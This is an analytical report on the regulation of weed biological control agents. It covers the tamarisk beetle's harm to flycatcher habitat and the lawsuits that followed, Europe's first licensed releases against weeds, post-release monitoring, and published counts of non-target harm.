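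The people most affected by the cancellation were often far from the flycatcher. The Wildlife Management Institute's *Saltcedar, Flycatcher and Saltcedar Leaf Beetle* (2010) reports that 11 of the 13 program states were outside the bird's historical breeding range. Dan Bean, a scientist in the program, complained that the ban came two weeks before the field season and set back work on tamarisk just as researchers needed to monitor the beetles.

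The beetles on the Virgin River had come from the earlier Delta trial, not from the 13-state program, so ending that program did not remove their source. Stopping new shipments was still sensible, because it made people less likely to carry beetles to rivers the insects hadn't reached. But APHIS had already lost control of the outcome during the trial phase, when permits allowed beetles out of their cages.

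### What happened to the flycatcher

The beetles then spread about 25 miles a year. By 2025, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, they occurred across the flycatcher's breeding range, except perhaps in coastal California. Their effect on nesting has varied from river to river.

At St George, flycatchers had native trees nearby, and many moved to them in 2010. Only 30 percent of nests succeeded that year, but the success rate passed 70 percent in 2013 and 2017, when most birds were back in tamarisk and the beetles stripped it after the peak of nesting. Defoliation came early enough to harm nesting again in 2018 and 2019. In 2025 it didn't begin until mid-August, and 8 of 12 nests succeeded. But nearly all of those nests were in mostly native vegetation, so the result is weak evidence of how the birds fare in tamarisk. The numbers are also small, and predators and cowbirds, which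 lay their eggs in other birds' nests, destroy many nests with or without beetles.

The flycatchers at Mormon Mesa, farther down the Virgin River in Nevada, had no native vegetation nearby. Two years of defoliation killed back 84 percent of the tamarisk, and breeding success and the number of birds fell. On the lower Colorado River, surveyors found no flycatcher territories below Hoover Dam in 2024, compared with about 30 at the peak in 2004. The beetles can't have caused all of that decline, because it began before they arrived in 2017, and fire and river regulation also damaged the habitat.

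Nobody has yet measured the overall effect on the subspecies. The Fish and Wildlife Service expects territories to decline in central Arizona, where beetles have recently reached two of the largest populations. Stripped tamarisk can also make fires worse. In May 2025 the Bryce Fire burned 3,294 acres along the Gila River, in an area that beetles had periodically defoliated. Surveyors had counted 331 territories in preserves there the year before.

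Supporters of the beetles argue that native plants will eventually benefit. Dudley and colleagues report that vegetation recovered at some sites, and that flycatchers increased at two reservoirs after willows regrew or became established. The Fish and Wildlife Service agrees that new willows helped at one of them, Elephant Butte in New Mexico, but attributes the willows to a falling lake level. Along the lower Colorado, Virgin and Rio Grande rivers, it reports no new nesting habitat where beetles damaged tamarisk that flycatchers had used. Recovery after beetle damage therefore seems to depend mainly on water.

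### The duty to conserve the bird

The Center for Biological Diversity sued again in September 2013, arguing that USDA should have done more than end the program. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada rejected most of the claims in 2017. It held that ending the releases had not violated the duty to avoid jeopardizing an endangered species, partly because Utah officials, rather than federal ones, had moved the beetles to St George.

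USDA also won under NEPA. The court held that an agency has to update a full environmental impact statement when new information appears, but not a short environmental assessment, and APHIS had written only assessments. In effect, because APHIS had found that the beetles would do no significant harm, it did not have to revisit that finding when its assumptions proved wrong.

The plaintiffs won on one point, the Endangered Species Act's separate requirement that agencies carry out programs to conserve listed species. The court found that cancelling permits didn't meet this duty because it did nothing to reverse the continuing damage. The *Remedial Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada in June 2018 gave USDA and APHIS 15 months to prepare a conservation program. The agencies had to consider paying for willows and cottonwoods at threatened sites and discouraging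 the movement of beetles within states, but they could choose their own measures.

APHIS completed its plan in September 2019, nine years after the memo. It committed to supporting existing conservation projects, monitoring the beetles' effects and contributing money as its budget allowed. It has no power to make landowners plant willows or water managers leave more water in rivers.

The flycatcher was still on the endangered list in the service's August 2025 review. The moratorium appears to remain in force in 2026, since APHIS still tells landowners in its public notice not to move the beetles and says it no longer issues interstate permits.

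### Why the safeguards failed

Officials had considered what would happen to the habitat, although one explanation is that they neglected it and studied only what the beetles would eat. Dudley and colleagues list the concerns that halted the program for consultation in the 1990s, including overheated nests and tamarisk dying too fast for native plants to replace it. The distance rule and the day-length limit were attempts to deal with the beetles' spread. The lawsuits concern damage to tamarisk, the plant the beetles were supposed to attack, so a perfect host-range test would not have prevented the lawsuits.

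The officials had asked the right questions but relied too heavily on their predictions. The day-length limit was especially weak, because natural selection can change when an insect goes dormant. Even if the beetles had taken at least a decade to adapt, as forecast, that delay would have been a poor safeguard for a permanent release. In 2005, APHIS still assumed the beetles would spread slowly, although their area in the trials had grown at least fiftyfold in a single year.

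A second explanation is that the approval was sound but people broke its conditions. The Utah officials broke the rule against moving beetles without a permit, and the court found no evidence in the record that any other site had contributed to the southward spread.

But the breach probably only hastened the beetles' arrival. At 25 miles a year, beetles from Delta could have covered the 165 miles to St George in about seven years, though early dormancy might have slowed them. The Tunisian species also reached flycatcher habitat from Texas, spreading up the Rio Grande in New Mexico and along the Gila River in Arizona. Greg Beatty, who led the Fish and Wildlife Service's work on flycatcher recovery, told the Arizona Daily Independent that, in retrospect, no geographical boundary would have contained the beetles.

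Other safeguards were never binding. USDA's early proposal included replanting several years before the beetles arrived, if monitoring showed a need. But the court found that APHIS had committed to remedial work only at its own sites in the 2005 program, all in the north. The Fish and Wildlife Service left landowners and land managers to deal with unexpected effects elsewhere, so APHIS was not obliged to plant willows along the Virgin River.

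Planting could have helped where there was enough water. Between 2011 and 2013, Utah's wildlife agency and its partners thinned tamarisk at one site near St George, planted willows and redirected water into the habitat. Edwards and Woodhouse report that flycatchers have bred there every year since 2021, and that the site produced 9 of the area's 16 fledglings in 2025. Breeding began about eight years after the work finished, but the beetles, with human help, reached St George's nests seven years after the first open releases. The willows would therefore have had to be planted before the first open release to be ready in time. A permit condition requiring this would probably have protected the flycatcher better than the distance rule, because it would not have depended on where the beetles went or who moved them.

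## Europe's first release against a weed: the Japanese knotweed psyllid

The tamarisk program depended on forecasts of where the beetles would go. England used different safeguards when it approved the knotweed psyllid, *Aphalara itadori*, in 2010, ten years before APHIS did. Officials allowed releases at only a few isolated sites and had a plan to eradicate the insect if something went wrong. The United Kingdom was then in the European Union, and no EU government is known to have licensed an insect against a weed before.

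### How far the claim to be first holds

Europe had long supplied other continents with biological control agents for weeds. Shaw's *Classical Biological Control of Weeds in Europe* lists European countries as the source of such agents 425 times, most often France (120) and Italy (72), and estimates that the true number is closer to 500. Shaw led the psyllid research at CABI, an international agricultural research organization.

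The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) coordinates plant-health policy among governments in and beyond the EU. Its *First release of Aphalara itadori to control Fallopia japonica in the UK* (2010) overgeneralizes in calling the psyllid the first classical release against an invasive plant in Europe. Scientists had released a moth against ragweed in Russia in 1969, and later a leaf beetle in Russia, Georgia, Ukraine and Yugoslavia.

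Shaw, Ellison and colleagues (2017), in *Weed biological control in the European Union*, make the narrower claim that the psyllid's release was the first officially sanctioned release of a weed agent in the EU. They also describe a 1969 trial of a French leaf beetle that eats creeping thistle, carried out in Britain before it joined the European Community. Some of the beetles were outside cages, but none survived the winter, and it isn't clear whether anyone had authorized the work.

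European countries were much less hesitant to release agents that attack insects. Shaw (2019) counts more than 300 releases of 176 species of predators and parasitoids, many of them made with very little regulation.

### Two permissions for one insect

Japanese knotweed costs Great Britain about £165 million a year, most of it paid by developers and homeowners, according to Shaw and colleagues. Surveys in Japan found 186 insect species and more than 40 fungi attacking the plant, and the researchers judged the psyllid the best candidate.

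A government press release of July 2009, carried by Wired-Gov, says CABI tested the insect on 87 non-target plant types, while EPPO puts the total at over 90. EPPO also reports that the psyllid could not survive and develop even on knotweed's closest relatives in the UK. But the press release names a few closely related knotweeds, all non-native, as potential hosts. Both statements can be true if EPPO meant native relatives.

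England had no law specifically for biological control agents, so CABI needed permission under two laws written for other purposes. The Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 requires a licence to release an animal that isn't ordinarily resident in Great Britain. Plant-health rules also applied, because the psyllid was an organism likely to injure plants. To release it from quarantine, CABI had to submit a pest risk analysis, the method that ISPM 3 also relies on. EPPO had a template for this analysis, but the wildlife application needed a new form.

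According to Shaw and colleagues, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment, a panel of scientists who advise ministers, next asked how the psyllid might affect other species through the food web. CABI ran more quarantine studies to answer this, and three anonymous experts then reviewed the data. After a three-month public consultation and advice from the chief scientist, the decision went to a minister.

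EPPO reports that 42 respondents favored the release and 20 opposed it. Some doubted that the insect would work. Beckett wrote in *Defra release psyllid to biologically control Japanese knotweed* that his firm, a knotweed consultancy with a commercial interest in the outcome, remained skeptical after attending a workshop on the proposal. Defra, the environment ministry, approved the release on 9 March 2010.

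### Releasing the psyllid in stages

The government planned to start with a few sites, which it kept secret, and allow wider release in England and Wales later. Morelle (2010) reported that researchers would also plant British relatives of knotweed at the first sites, to check that the psyllid attacked only the invasive plant. This was in effect an open-field host-range test in Britain, which officials licensed as a release. It had the usual weakness of choice tests, which is that the psyllid always had knotweed within reach.

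According to Shaw and colleagues, no earlier release of an agent against a weed, anywhere, had come with an eradication plan. They call the English process completely impractical by the standards of more experienced countries, but think that much caution was justified for Europe's first attempt.

A staged release is meant to keep a mistake reversible while people learn from the field. The mistake can be reversed only while the released population is small enough to remove, and a population that small may do too little damage to other plants for anyone to detect.

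During the program in England, from 2010 to 2015, psyllids survived the winter at some sites, but the populations died out or stayed small. The Ecologist's *Japanese knotweed* reported no harm to native species, but also that the populations were too small for conclusive results. The absence of harm is therefore weak evidence that a large population would be safe.

The safeguards may have contributed to the failure. Researchers released insects only once a season, on small, isolated patches of knotweed. Shaw and colleagues also blame unseasonal weather and the insects' long captivity. The insects had spent almost 90 generations in a growth room kept constantly at Japanese summer conditions.

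In 2015 CABI collected fresh psyllids from the original population in Japan and began testing them in the field. It planned to breed from those that survived an English winter and release them repeatedly in large riverside stands of knotweed. APHIS later approved a different strain, the Murakami. Breeding from winter survivors should make the insect more likely to establish, but it would also make it harder to eradicate, so the contingency plan would need another review before each wider release.

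### A fungus that could cross the Channel

CABI's next agent was a rust fungus from India to control Himalayan balsam, a tall annual that crowds riverbanks. The researchers tested it on 74 plant species and ten ornamental varieties. Only the target and one other non-native balsam, an ornamental of little commercial value, were fully susceptible.

The Wildlife and Countryside Act doesn't regulate microorganisms, so the rust needed only the plant-health approval. This was harder to get than it had been for the psyllid, when England had simply kept the member states informed through the EU's Standing Committee on Plant Health. This time the committee withheld its endorsement because the risk analysis considered only the UK, and it asked the British minister to delay.

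Shaw and colleagues call this understandable. Nobody can contain rust spores, which might cross the Channel on the wind, so an eradication plan was impossible. The researchers met the committee on 26 June 2014 and revised the analysis to cover all of Europe, and the committee accepted it on 18 July. Three weeks is too short for new host-range tests, so the committee must have accepted a wider analysis of largely existing evidence. The first field release followed in August.

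The rust infected some British balsam populations heavily and others hardly at all, probably because people had introduced the plant more than once. CABI then proposed a strain from Pakistan and tested it on balsam's closest relatives. Defra allowed the strain out of quarantine in early 2017 after an internal consultation.

### Portugal's gall wasp

Sydney golden wattle (*Acacia longifolia*) has replaced native plants along much of Portugal's coast. In November 2015 researchers released *Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae*, the same gall wasp that New Zealand has approved. Females lay eggs in the flower buds, which grow into galls instead of flowers.

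Authorization took 12 years and included tests on 40 plant species. After Portugal told the European Commission of its plans, the member states and the Commission agreed to ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and plant health, about the risk to the whole EU. *The EFSA assessment of Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae as biocontrol agent* (Jeger, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) describes this as EFSA's first assessment of an agent against an invasive plant. The request has a 2014 reference number and EFSA adopted its opinion on 19 March 2015, so EFSA's part took less than 15 months of the 12 years.

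EFSA's *Risk to plant health in the EU territory of the intentional release* (2015) follows the usual pest procedure, with the word "pest" replaced by "BCA", for biological control agent. The panel rated the wasp moderately likely to establish in Portugal and to spread beyond the target area. It expected moderate effects on two ornamental wattles, one of them the target species, which some nurseries sell. It expected minor effects on other plants but wanted further investigation of a third wattle and of *Cytisus striatus*, a broom. It called for monitoring and for sentinel plants, which staff put out to detect unwanted attack.

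The rating scale is poorly suited to biological control agents. EFSA rated the wasp's effect on invasive wattle as "massive", the same word it would use for the worst pest damage, although here it meant success. The panel also did not weigh benefits against harms, leaving that to the decision makers.

Very few people in Europe knew the subject. The panel's three-person working group on the wasp included Shaw, and the Portuguese applicant supplied the test data and spoke at its hearing. *EFSA opinion on the use of Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae against invasive A. longifolia* (Vos, Pautasso and Jeger, 2015) describes the panel's proposal for later cases. One group of specialists would assess the agent for the EU or a climatic region, and a separate group of independent scientists would review their work.

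| | Knotweed psyllid | Balsam rust | Wattle gall wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | England, 2010 | England, 2014 | Portugal, 2015 |
| Plants tested | 87 or more | 74 species, 10 varieties | 40 species |
| Area the EU wanted assessed | None specified | All of Europe | All of the EU |
| EFSA opinion | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Weak establishment | Varies with the balsam's origin | Established and spreading |

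The wasp has done far better than the psyllid. It first had to adjust its life cycle to Northern Hemisphere seasons, because researchers had imported it from South Africa. By the summer of 2016, adults had emerged at four of the eight original sites. Agroportal's *Inseto da Austrália reduz significativamente o potencial invasor da acácia-de-espigas em Portugal* reports that branches with galls produced 84 percent fewer pods and 95 percent fewer seeds. These figures overstate the effect on a whole stand if some of its branches have no galls.

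*Australian insect reduces 'Acacia longifolia' seed production by up to 98%* (Machado, 2025) reports that wattle seed production in coastal dunes has fallen by up to 98 percent. But wattle seeds survive in the soil for decades. *Managing the Seed Legacy*, on the Environment & Society Portal, reports signs that the buried seed stock was stabilizing five years after the wasp established, so land managers will be dealing with seedlings for a long time.

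The safety evidence is also favorable. Machado (2025), in *UC scientists confirm ecological safety of the first biological control agent released*, reports minimal impact on native biodiversity. Most of these findings come from the University of Coimbra, which helped run the release.

### A patchwork of national rules

The EU has no dedicated approval procedure for classical biological control agents. Agents that eat plants come under plant-health law, which gives other member states a way to intervene. Agents that attack insects come largely under national laws, which differ between countries.

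National rules on releasing the weevil *Stenopelmus rufinasus* differ widely. The weevil eats water fern, a floating American weed, and probably reached Europe by accident on imported plants. England and Wales treat it as ordinarily resident because it has been there for about a century, so CABI can rear it and send it to infested ponds without a release licence. Shaw notes that Scotland would require a licence, and that the Netherlands, France and Belgium each have to use weevils from populations already living in that country.

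Governments may also want their own evidence. In 2013 the Dutch authorities paid for extra tests on the knotweed psyllid, according to CABI (2014), although England had already released it. When England consulted on a weevil against floating pennywort, Defra's *Summary and review of consultation responses* recorded a question from Denmark.

Other states have good reason to take an interest in a release, because agents can cross borders. EFSA judged the wasp likely to spread from northern Portugal to Galicia, in Spain, where its host grows nearby. People might also carry an agent across a border without permission. The EU committee is stronger than the FAO code's clause on consulting neighbors, since it delayed the rust's release, but its remit is limited to plant health.

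### The EPPO decision scheme

EPPO's *Decision-support scheme for import and release of biological control agents* (PM 6/04, 2018) is an attempt to harmonize assessments. It is guidance for governments and their plant-health offices and doesn't replace national law.

The assessor first identifies the agent and defines the area to assess. In the short version, the assessor then considers whether the agent is likely to establish, disperse and harm other species. If it could do unacceptable harm, the assessor recommends release only if its environmental benefits are likely to "significantly exceed" that harm. For classical weed agents, the assessor uses the full version from the start, answering each question about establishment, spread and environmental effects with a rating and a level of uncertainty.

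The scheme improves on ordinary pest risk analysis by counting benefits. It also takes some account of permanence, because under the short version harm to other species is acceptable without further weighing only if it is unlikely, limited and transient. Assessors using the full version consider whether the agent is highly adaptable, a question that would have been useful for the tamarisk beetles. A highly adaptable agent's assessment may need revision sooner.

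Its weak point is that the assessor can choose any area from part of one country to the whole EPPO region. A government could still assess only its own territory, as the UK mistakenly did with the rust.

### What recent EU law covers

The EU's 2014 regulation on invasive species gives governments a reason to look for agents but doesn't create a route to approve them. Once the EU lists a widespread species, member states have 18 months to put management measures in place. Shaw and colleagues point out that this is too short to develop an agent, though some listed weeds already have agents proven elsewhere.

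More recent proposals have concentrated on biopesticides. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to food and feed safety law, including faster approval of biological pesticides. This could help a company that sells a spray containing bacteria or fungal spores, but it would do little for the psyllid or the gall wasp because the EU's pesticide regulation doesn't cover insects. The regulation does cover microorganisms, so it is less clear whether it applies to a fungus like the balsam rust. Shaw argues that only formulated products placed on the market belong under the regulation, since a classical agent isn't labelled or sold and has no user.

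### Why it took so long

Gaps in the law explain, at best, only part of why Europe took so long to release an agent against a weed. England approved the psyllid under a 1981 wildlife act and ordinary plant-health rules, so it could probably have approved a weed agent decades earlier. Europeans had also released agents against insect pests despite weak regulation. The lack of a known procedure may still have discouraged applicants, who couldn't predict what officials would ask for.

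Some weeds went without a licensed agent because they have native relatives in Europe. An EU-funded project from 2002 to 2005 looked for insects and fungi to control giant hogweed and found none specific enough. But eight of the 20 promising European targets on Shaw's list, including wattle, have no native species in the same genus, and they also went without a licensed agent for decades.

Caution and cost fit the record better, and they are hard to separate. In the 1980s researchers found highly specific South African moths to control bracken in Britain. Officials asked for a quarantine field cage to confirm the tests, and the expense ended the project. Bracken was a poor first choice anyway, since it is native and shelters rare butterflies and moths. Shaw and colleagues, who want more releases, mostly blame policymakers' ignorance of the method and aversion to risk.

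The ragweed beetle *Ophraella communa* suggests that caution delayed a real benefit. European researchers had given it low priority because it could complete its life cycle on sunflower in the laboratory. It apparently arrived by accident, and was found near Milan's airport in 2013. Airborne ragweed pollen around Milan was about 80 percent lower in 2013 and 2014 than before, and the weather didn't explain the drop. Ragweed costs Europe an estimated €4.5 billion a year in allergies and lost crops. Field studies in China had found little risk of serious damage to sunflowers, but researchers in Europe were still testing native plants several years after the beetle arrived, so its success doesn't prove that the original caution was wrong.

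The first applicant in each country also had to teach officials how to decide on a release. Later applicants had an easier time. After the gall wasp, Portuguese authorities were much faster to permit host-range tests on two weevils intended to control other wattles. A shared European assessment would spread the work of the first application across countries with the same weed, but in 2017 Shaw and colleagues still described biological weed control as a national concern with little regional coordination.

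## Monitoring after release, the record of harm, and whether the rules are too strict

Researchers can judge whether Europe was right to be wary of the ragweed beetle only by monitoring what such insects do in the field after release. Few regimes require such monitoring. Scientists who want more releases point to reviews that found serious harm from about 1 percent of weed control agents. Critics reply that these reviews can count only the harm that somebody noticed.

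### What the regimes require after a release

American researchers are supposed to include a monitoring plan when they petition to release a weed biocontrol agent. *Why has it taken so long to Permit new Weed Biocontrol Agents?* (Tichenor 2017), a presentation by an APHIS official, lists the plan among the items the agency looks for. But the permit doesn't necessarily require researchers to carry out the plan, and APHIS attached no special conditions to its permits for the knotweed psyllid.

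| Regime | Who must monitor | For how long, and for what | What a bad finding can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1984 Act | Nobody | Not specified | The minister can revoke the declaration if the council agrees unanimously |
| New Zealand, full release | Nobody | The approval can't require it | No reassessment |
| New Zealand, conditional release | Whoever the controls name | Normally up to five years, for effects the controls name | Reassessment |
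| United States | The petitioner proposes a plan | No standard period | APHIS can cancel permits |
| England, psyllid release | The researchers | 2010 to 2015, including attack on native relatives | An eradication plan |
| ISPM 3 | The authority may | Not specified | Emergency action |

Public money usually pays for any monitoring, since classical agents aren't sold. CSIRO's *Biological control of invasive plants* (2017), an evaluation of the agency's own work, describes monitoring as important but often difficult to fund. The lack of legal consequences makes the expense even harder to justify. Much of the value of monitoring comes from improving decisions about other insects, which a single applicant has little reason to pay for.

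### How often researchers look

*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reviews attacks on non-target plants worldwide. It reports that systematic surveys of the plants most at risk are still rare and that records of attack too often begin with a chance observation.

New Zealand probably has the most thorough surveys. Its scientists had systematically checked 33 of the 50 weed agents released there by 2008, and eight agents were known to attack other plants. That is 16 percent of all the agents released but 24 percent of those surveyed. The second figure is the better estimate, because nobody had systematically checked the other 17. Hinz and colleagues couldn't make the same correction for other countries, which lack exact counts of the agents surveyed. Their global percentages therefore count unchecked agents as harmless.

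New Zealand researchers have also compared what agents attack in the field with what the original tests predicted. Faulty testing explained several of the unexpected attacks. For example, the broom seed beetle, *Bruchidius villosus*, attacked tree lucerne, a fodder shrub that scientists had judged safe using only choice tests, in which broom was always available. Seed-feeding insects depend on pods that are suitable for only a short time, so a beetle that is active when broom has none is in the same situation as one in a no-choice test.

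The comparisons also showed that risk assessments can overestimate harm. Researchers concluded in 2011 that New Zealand would not approve its two St John's wort beetles under the risk assessment then in use. Both beetles had been released decades earlier, and there was no evidence that they had reduced populations of the weed's native relatives.

A 2015 New Zealand model could help reduce both kinds of error. It predicts whether an agent will use a plant in the field from how well the agent performed on that plant in the laboratory, compared with the target plant. A regulator could use such a model to consider how much an agent feeds on a plant in the laboratory, rather than only whether it feeds.

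### Two counts of harm from weed agents

*What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, a 2014 review by Suckling and Sforza, grades harm on a five-step scale adapted from New Zealand's regulator. "Minimal" means occasional feeding with little successful development. "Minor" means damage from which the plants recover. The three higher grades, "moderate", "major" and "massive", involve effects on whole plant populations, and only these count as significant.

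Hinz and colleagues instead sort attacks by whether they last:

- **Collateral damage** happens when an agent runs out of its target weed and briefly feeds on unrelated plants nearby. It can't develop on them, so the damage ends within days or weeks.
- **Spillover** affects plants in the weed's own family. The agent may develop on them but can't maintain a population there without the weed.
- **Sustained attack** continues without the weed, because the agent can live on the other plant indefinitely.

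| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents counted | 512, to May 2012 | 457, to 2008 |
| Agents recorded attacking other plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Agents judged to harm or threaten plant populations | 4 (0.8%) | 3, counting the cactus moth (0.7%) |

Hinz and colleagues counted fewer agents overall but found more that attacked other plants. They had searched theses and unpublished reports, asked individual researchers, and included brief damage in their definition of an attack. The wider search revealed more attacks but no more cases of serious harm, which is moderately reassuring.

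Both percentages include agents that never established and so had little chance to do harm. Hinz and colleagues have abundance ratings for 652 of the 1,517 releases they studied. Of these, 85 (13 percent) led to attacks on other plants, compared with 8 percent of all releases. Serious harm remains rare after a similar correction. If a third of Suckling and Sforza's 512 agents failed to establish, roughly the Australian failure rate, their four harmful agents make up 1.2 percent of the rest.

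Hinz and colleagues divided the attacks into 132 cases. They classified 19 as collateral damage, 58 as spillover and 43 as sustained attack, and couldn't classify the other 12. They know of no spillover that has reduced a plant population, but few studies have investigated this.

One of the better studies followed a weevil that Canada released in 1997 against houndstongue. For three years, researchers monitored a native plant of the same family at sites with and without houndstongue. The weevil attacked the native plant, but the attacks didn't persist where houndstongue was absent. In population models, the weevil reduced houndstongue populations but not those of the native plant.

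The record has improved. Of the releases up to 1960, 14.8 percent led to attacks on other plants, compared with 5.3 percent of those from 1991 to 2008. The share of agents responsible for sustained attacks fell from 12 percent to 1 percent. Some of the improvement may be because recent agents have had less time to spread and attract attention.

Scientists failed to predict 62 of the 132 cases. In 58 of those, the plant hadn't been on the test list, and in the other four, scientists had tested the plant and wrongly judged it safe. The 62 don't include another 21 cases in which scientists could have expected some attack but underestimated how much there would be. A regulator who had approved a release based on those forecasts would reasonably count them as errors too.

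The local flora makes a large difference to whether native plants are attacked, as it did for the cactus moth. Among releases that led to attacks on plants other than the target weed, 87 percent of those in North America affected native species, compared with 48 percent in Australia. North America has more native plants closely related to its target weeds.

### The thistle weevil

The European weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* feeds on thistle seeds. Scientists released it in North America in 1969 to control musk thistle and other European thistles that had invaded rangeland. Field surveys in Europe had already found that its hosts included several genera of thistles, and North America has many native thistles. But officials in the 1960s didn't require tests on native plants. Researchers tested only one native species of *Cirsium*, the main genus at risk, and only to see whether adult weevils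 would feed on it.

The weevil suppressed the invasive thistles but also attacked native ones. Suckling and Sforza rate its effect on *Cirsium canescens*, a sparse native thistle, as major, citing evidence of local decline. Hinz and colleagues report models in which the weevil also hastens the extinction of Pitcher's thistle, which is officially listed as threatened in the United States and Canada. The weevil also indirectly harmed native picture-wing flies, which depend on thistle seeds and declined where the weevil ate those seeds. Louda and colleagues had documented this competition by 1997.

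Suckling and Sforza call the harm to native thistles foreseeable. Officials at the time valued rangeland and crops far more than native thistles, so they designed their tests mainly to show that the weevil was safe for crops. The decision to release it was sound by that standard. Public values later changed, but officials could not reverse the release. Smith (2025), in *2025 National Forum on Biological Control Conference (NFBCC) Summary*, describes a Californian pilot study, more than half a century after the release, that researchers hope will lead to insect repellents for seven endangered or threatened thistles.

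Changing values can't fully explain what happened with a second thistle weevil, *Larinus carlinae*. Canadian researchers tested it on five native *Cirsium* species and concluded that it was unlikely to attack native thistles. Canada released it in 1990, and it too now attacks several of them, including Pitcher's. European field surveys had shown that this weevil also used plants from several genera. Hinz and colleagues therefore want regulators to give more weight to what an agent eats in its home range.

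### Agents that attack insects

These percentages don't apply to agents released against insects. Hajek, Hurley and Kenis (2016) dispute many of the claims that such agents have done serious environmental harm, but call for more evaluation after release. Hinz and colleagues cite a study which found that researchers released increasingly specialized parasitic insects between 1985 and 2015.

Harm to insects is harder to detect than harm to plants. A botanist can return to a damaged thistle, but somebody usually has to collect and rear native caterpillars to find out whether a wasp is attacking them. Few places have records of native insects from before a release. Europe's many releases against insect pests are therefore weak evidence of safety.

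Agents can also decline long after they have established, when a five-year monitoring program would already have ended. Scientists introduced several natural enemies of the spongy moth, a forest pest, to North America, and many persisted for more than a century. Then a fungus arrived in 1989, apparently by accident, and outcompeted them. Smith reports that researchers studying recent outbreaks found no trace of the introduced parasitic fly that had once been the most abundant, and only a few individuals of two other once-common species.

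### The case that the rules are too strict

Australia released more weed agents in the 1990s than in any other decade, and releases fell sharply after 2000. Tighter rules may have contributed, but Cullen and colleagues report that the country also lost most of its specialists. The number of full-time scientists in the field fell from 33 in the early 1990s to 7.5 in 2013. Funding has since recovered, and in 2020–2022 another 25 agents were approved, awaiting approval or being tested. This suggests that lack of money limited releases more than the rules did.

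The evidence of delay is more direct in the United States, where Tichenor's timeline for a typical petition adds up to 50 months from submission to permit. The research before submission takes another three to seven years. Endangered species review takes 24 of the 50 months, and public comment takes one. APHIS considers every listed species in the 48 contiguous states, and possible harm to even a single plant can be an obstacle.

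Of the 15 petitions from 2012 to 2016 that Tichenor lists, only three had led to permits by April 2017. One of the most recent petitions was for a weevil to control garlic mustard, which APHIS has since cleared for release. Some delays have little to do with the agent's safety. According to Smith, opposition from beekeepers, who value Chinese tallow for honey, significantly delayed permits for two insects intended to control the tree.

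*Successes we may not have had* argues that the United States also rejects safe insects. By 2014, APHIS had refused to approve the release of a weevil, *Ceratapion basicorne*, against yellow starthistle because it might harm safflower, an oil crop. The weevil could develop on safflower in no-choice tests, but it did not attack the crop in five open-field experiments, and nobody had reported it on safflower in Eurasia, where both occur. APHIS's advisory group had recommended the release.

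The article then describes five successful agents that the authors think APHIS would reject today. One is *Chrysolina quadrigemina*, a beetle released in 1945 against St John's wort. In California, the weed had infested more than 800,000 hectares, and the beetle reduced it to less than 1 percent of that area. In the laboratory, the beetle could complete its life cycle on some of the weed's native relatives. It attacks one of them in the field, but that plant remains common.

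These examples show that strict rules can exclude a useful insect, but not how often this happens. They were deliberately chosen from agents that had worked and proved safe, and a similar list of agents that had caused harm would make the same rules look wise.

*Successes we may not have had* proposes that regulators weigh benefits against risks, rely more on field evidence and make monitoring of both the weed and other plants part of the release permit. It doesn't call for weaker safeguards across the board. Many critics of the current rules could accept the monitoring proposal.

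### What a year's delay costs

Supporters of biological control often cite Australia's average return of 23 to 1. According to ISAC (2016), a committee that advised the US government on invasive species, the figure comes from an assessment of all Australian weed programs from 1903 to 2005, including the failures. That makes it much stronger than an average of successes alone.

The average return over a century is a poor guide to whether a regulator should approve a particular insect. It includes the prickly pear campaign, and one enormous success can raise an average a great deal. The agents affected by a change in the rules would also be the doubtful ones, whose returns may differ from the average. The lack of monitoring makes estimates of benefits less reliable too. CSIRO values eight of its programs at about A$3.7 billion in total, but notes that there is little up-to-date data on how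 well agents work in the field.

A rough calculation for Paterson's curse shows what a year can cost. According to CSIRO, the weed caused nearly A$40 million a year in lost production in the 1970s. Suppose that a successful agent would eliminate half of that loss, starting 15 years after release, and would continue to do so indefinitely. Delaying the release by a year then costs one year's benefit, A$20 million, 15 years from now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, its present value is:

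20 ÷ 1.05¹⁵ ≈ A$9.6 million

Only about 35 percent of the agents released in Australia gave even partial control, which reduces the expected cost to about A$3.4 million. The cost would be higher if the weed spread during the delay or the agent worked sooner. If the benefits started after five years, for example, it would be A$5.5 million.

Whether another year of testing is worth A$3.4 million depends on what regulators learn from it. Suppose a bad release would cause a permanent loss worth A$100 million. The year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 3.4 percentage points. If the remaining chance of serious harm is about 1 percent, as the reviews suggest, even a perfect test would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded A$340 million. This is a good argument against adding a year of tests for every agent, but it is much weaker in the case of a thistle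 weevil released on a continent with many native thistles, where the risk is far above average. The calculation also assumes that people can put a price on the loss of a native species.

Hiring more reviewers would be a safer reform than cutting tests, because a year spent waiting for an official's review costs as much as a year of testing but adds no evidence. CSIRO's entire weed program cost only about A$6 million in 2016–17, so a few more salaries would cost little compared with delay in controlling one major weed.

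### The critics' reply

Critics such as the ecologist Daniel Simberloff have long argued that a lack of reported harm proves little when few people look for it. Suckling and Sforza accept that some effects may have gone unnoticed, but think researchers would probably have noticed a falling plant population. Hinz and colleagues similarly think major harm would probably have been noticed, at least in the countries that use biological control most.

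Serious harm can go unrecognized. In Jamaica, a botanist noticed the prickly pears declining but didn't know that the cactus moth was the cause. Such harm is probably much harder to miss in New Zealand, but a worldwide percentage for serious harm includes countries with few botanists and almost no surveys.

Reviews of direct attack also leave out most indirect harm. Hinz and colleagues excluded it because so few cases have been documented. Suckling and Sforza list four, two of which they consider hypothetical or still developing. One of these involves gall flies released against spotted knapweed in North America. The flies became abundant without controlling the weed, and deer mice eat their larvae. The extra food can increase the number of mice, which then eat more seeds of native plants. Even a perfectly host-specific insect can cause this kind of harm, so host-range tests can't detect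 it. Suckling and Sforza expect the effect to fade if knapweed declines, and they cite a New Zealand study that looked for indirect effects through natural enemies and found none.

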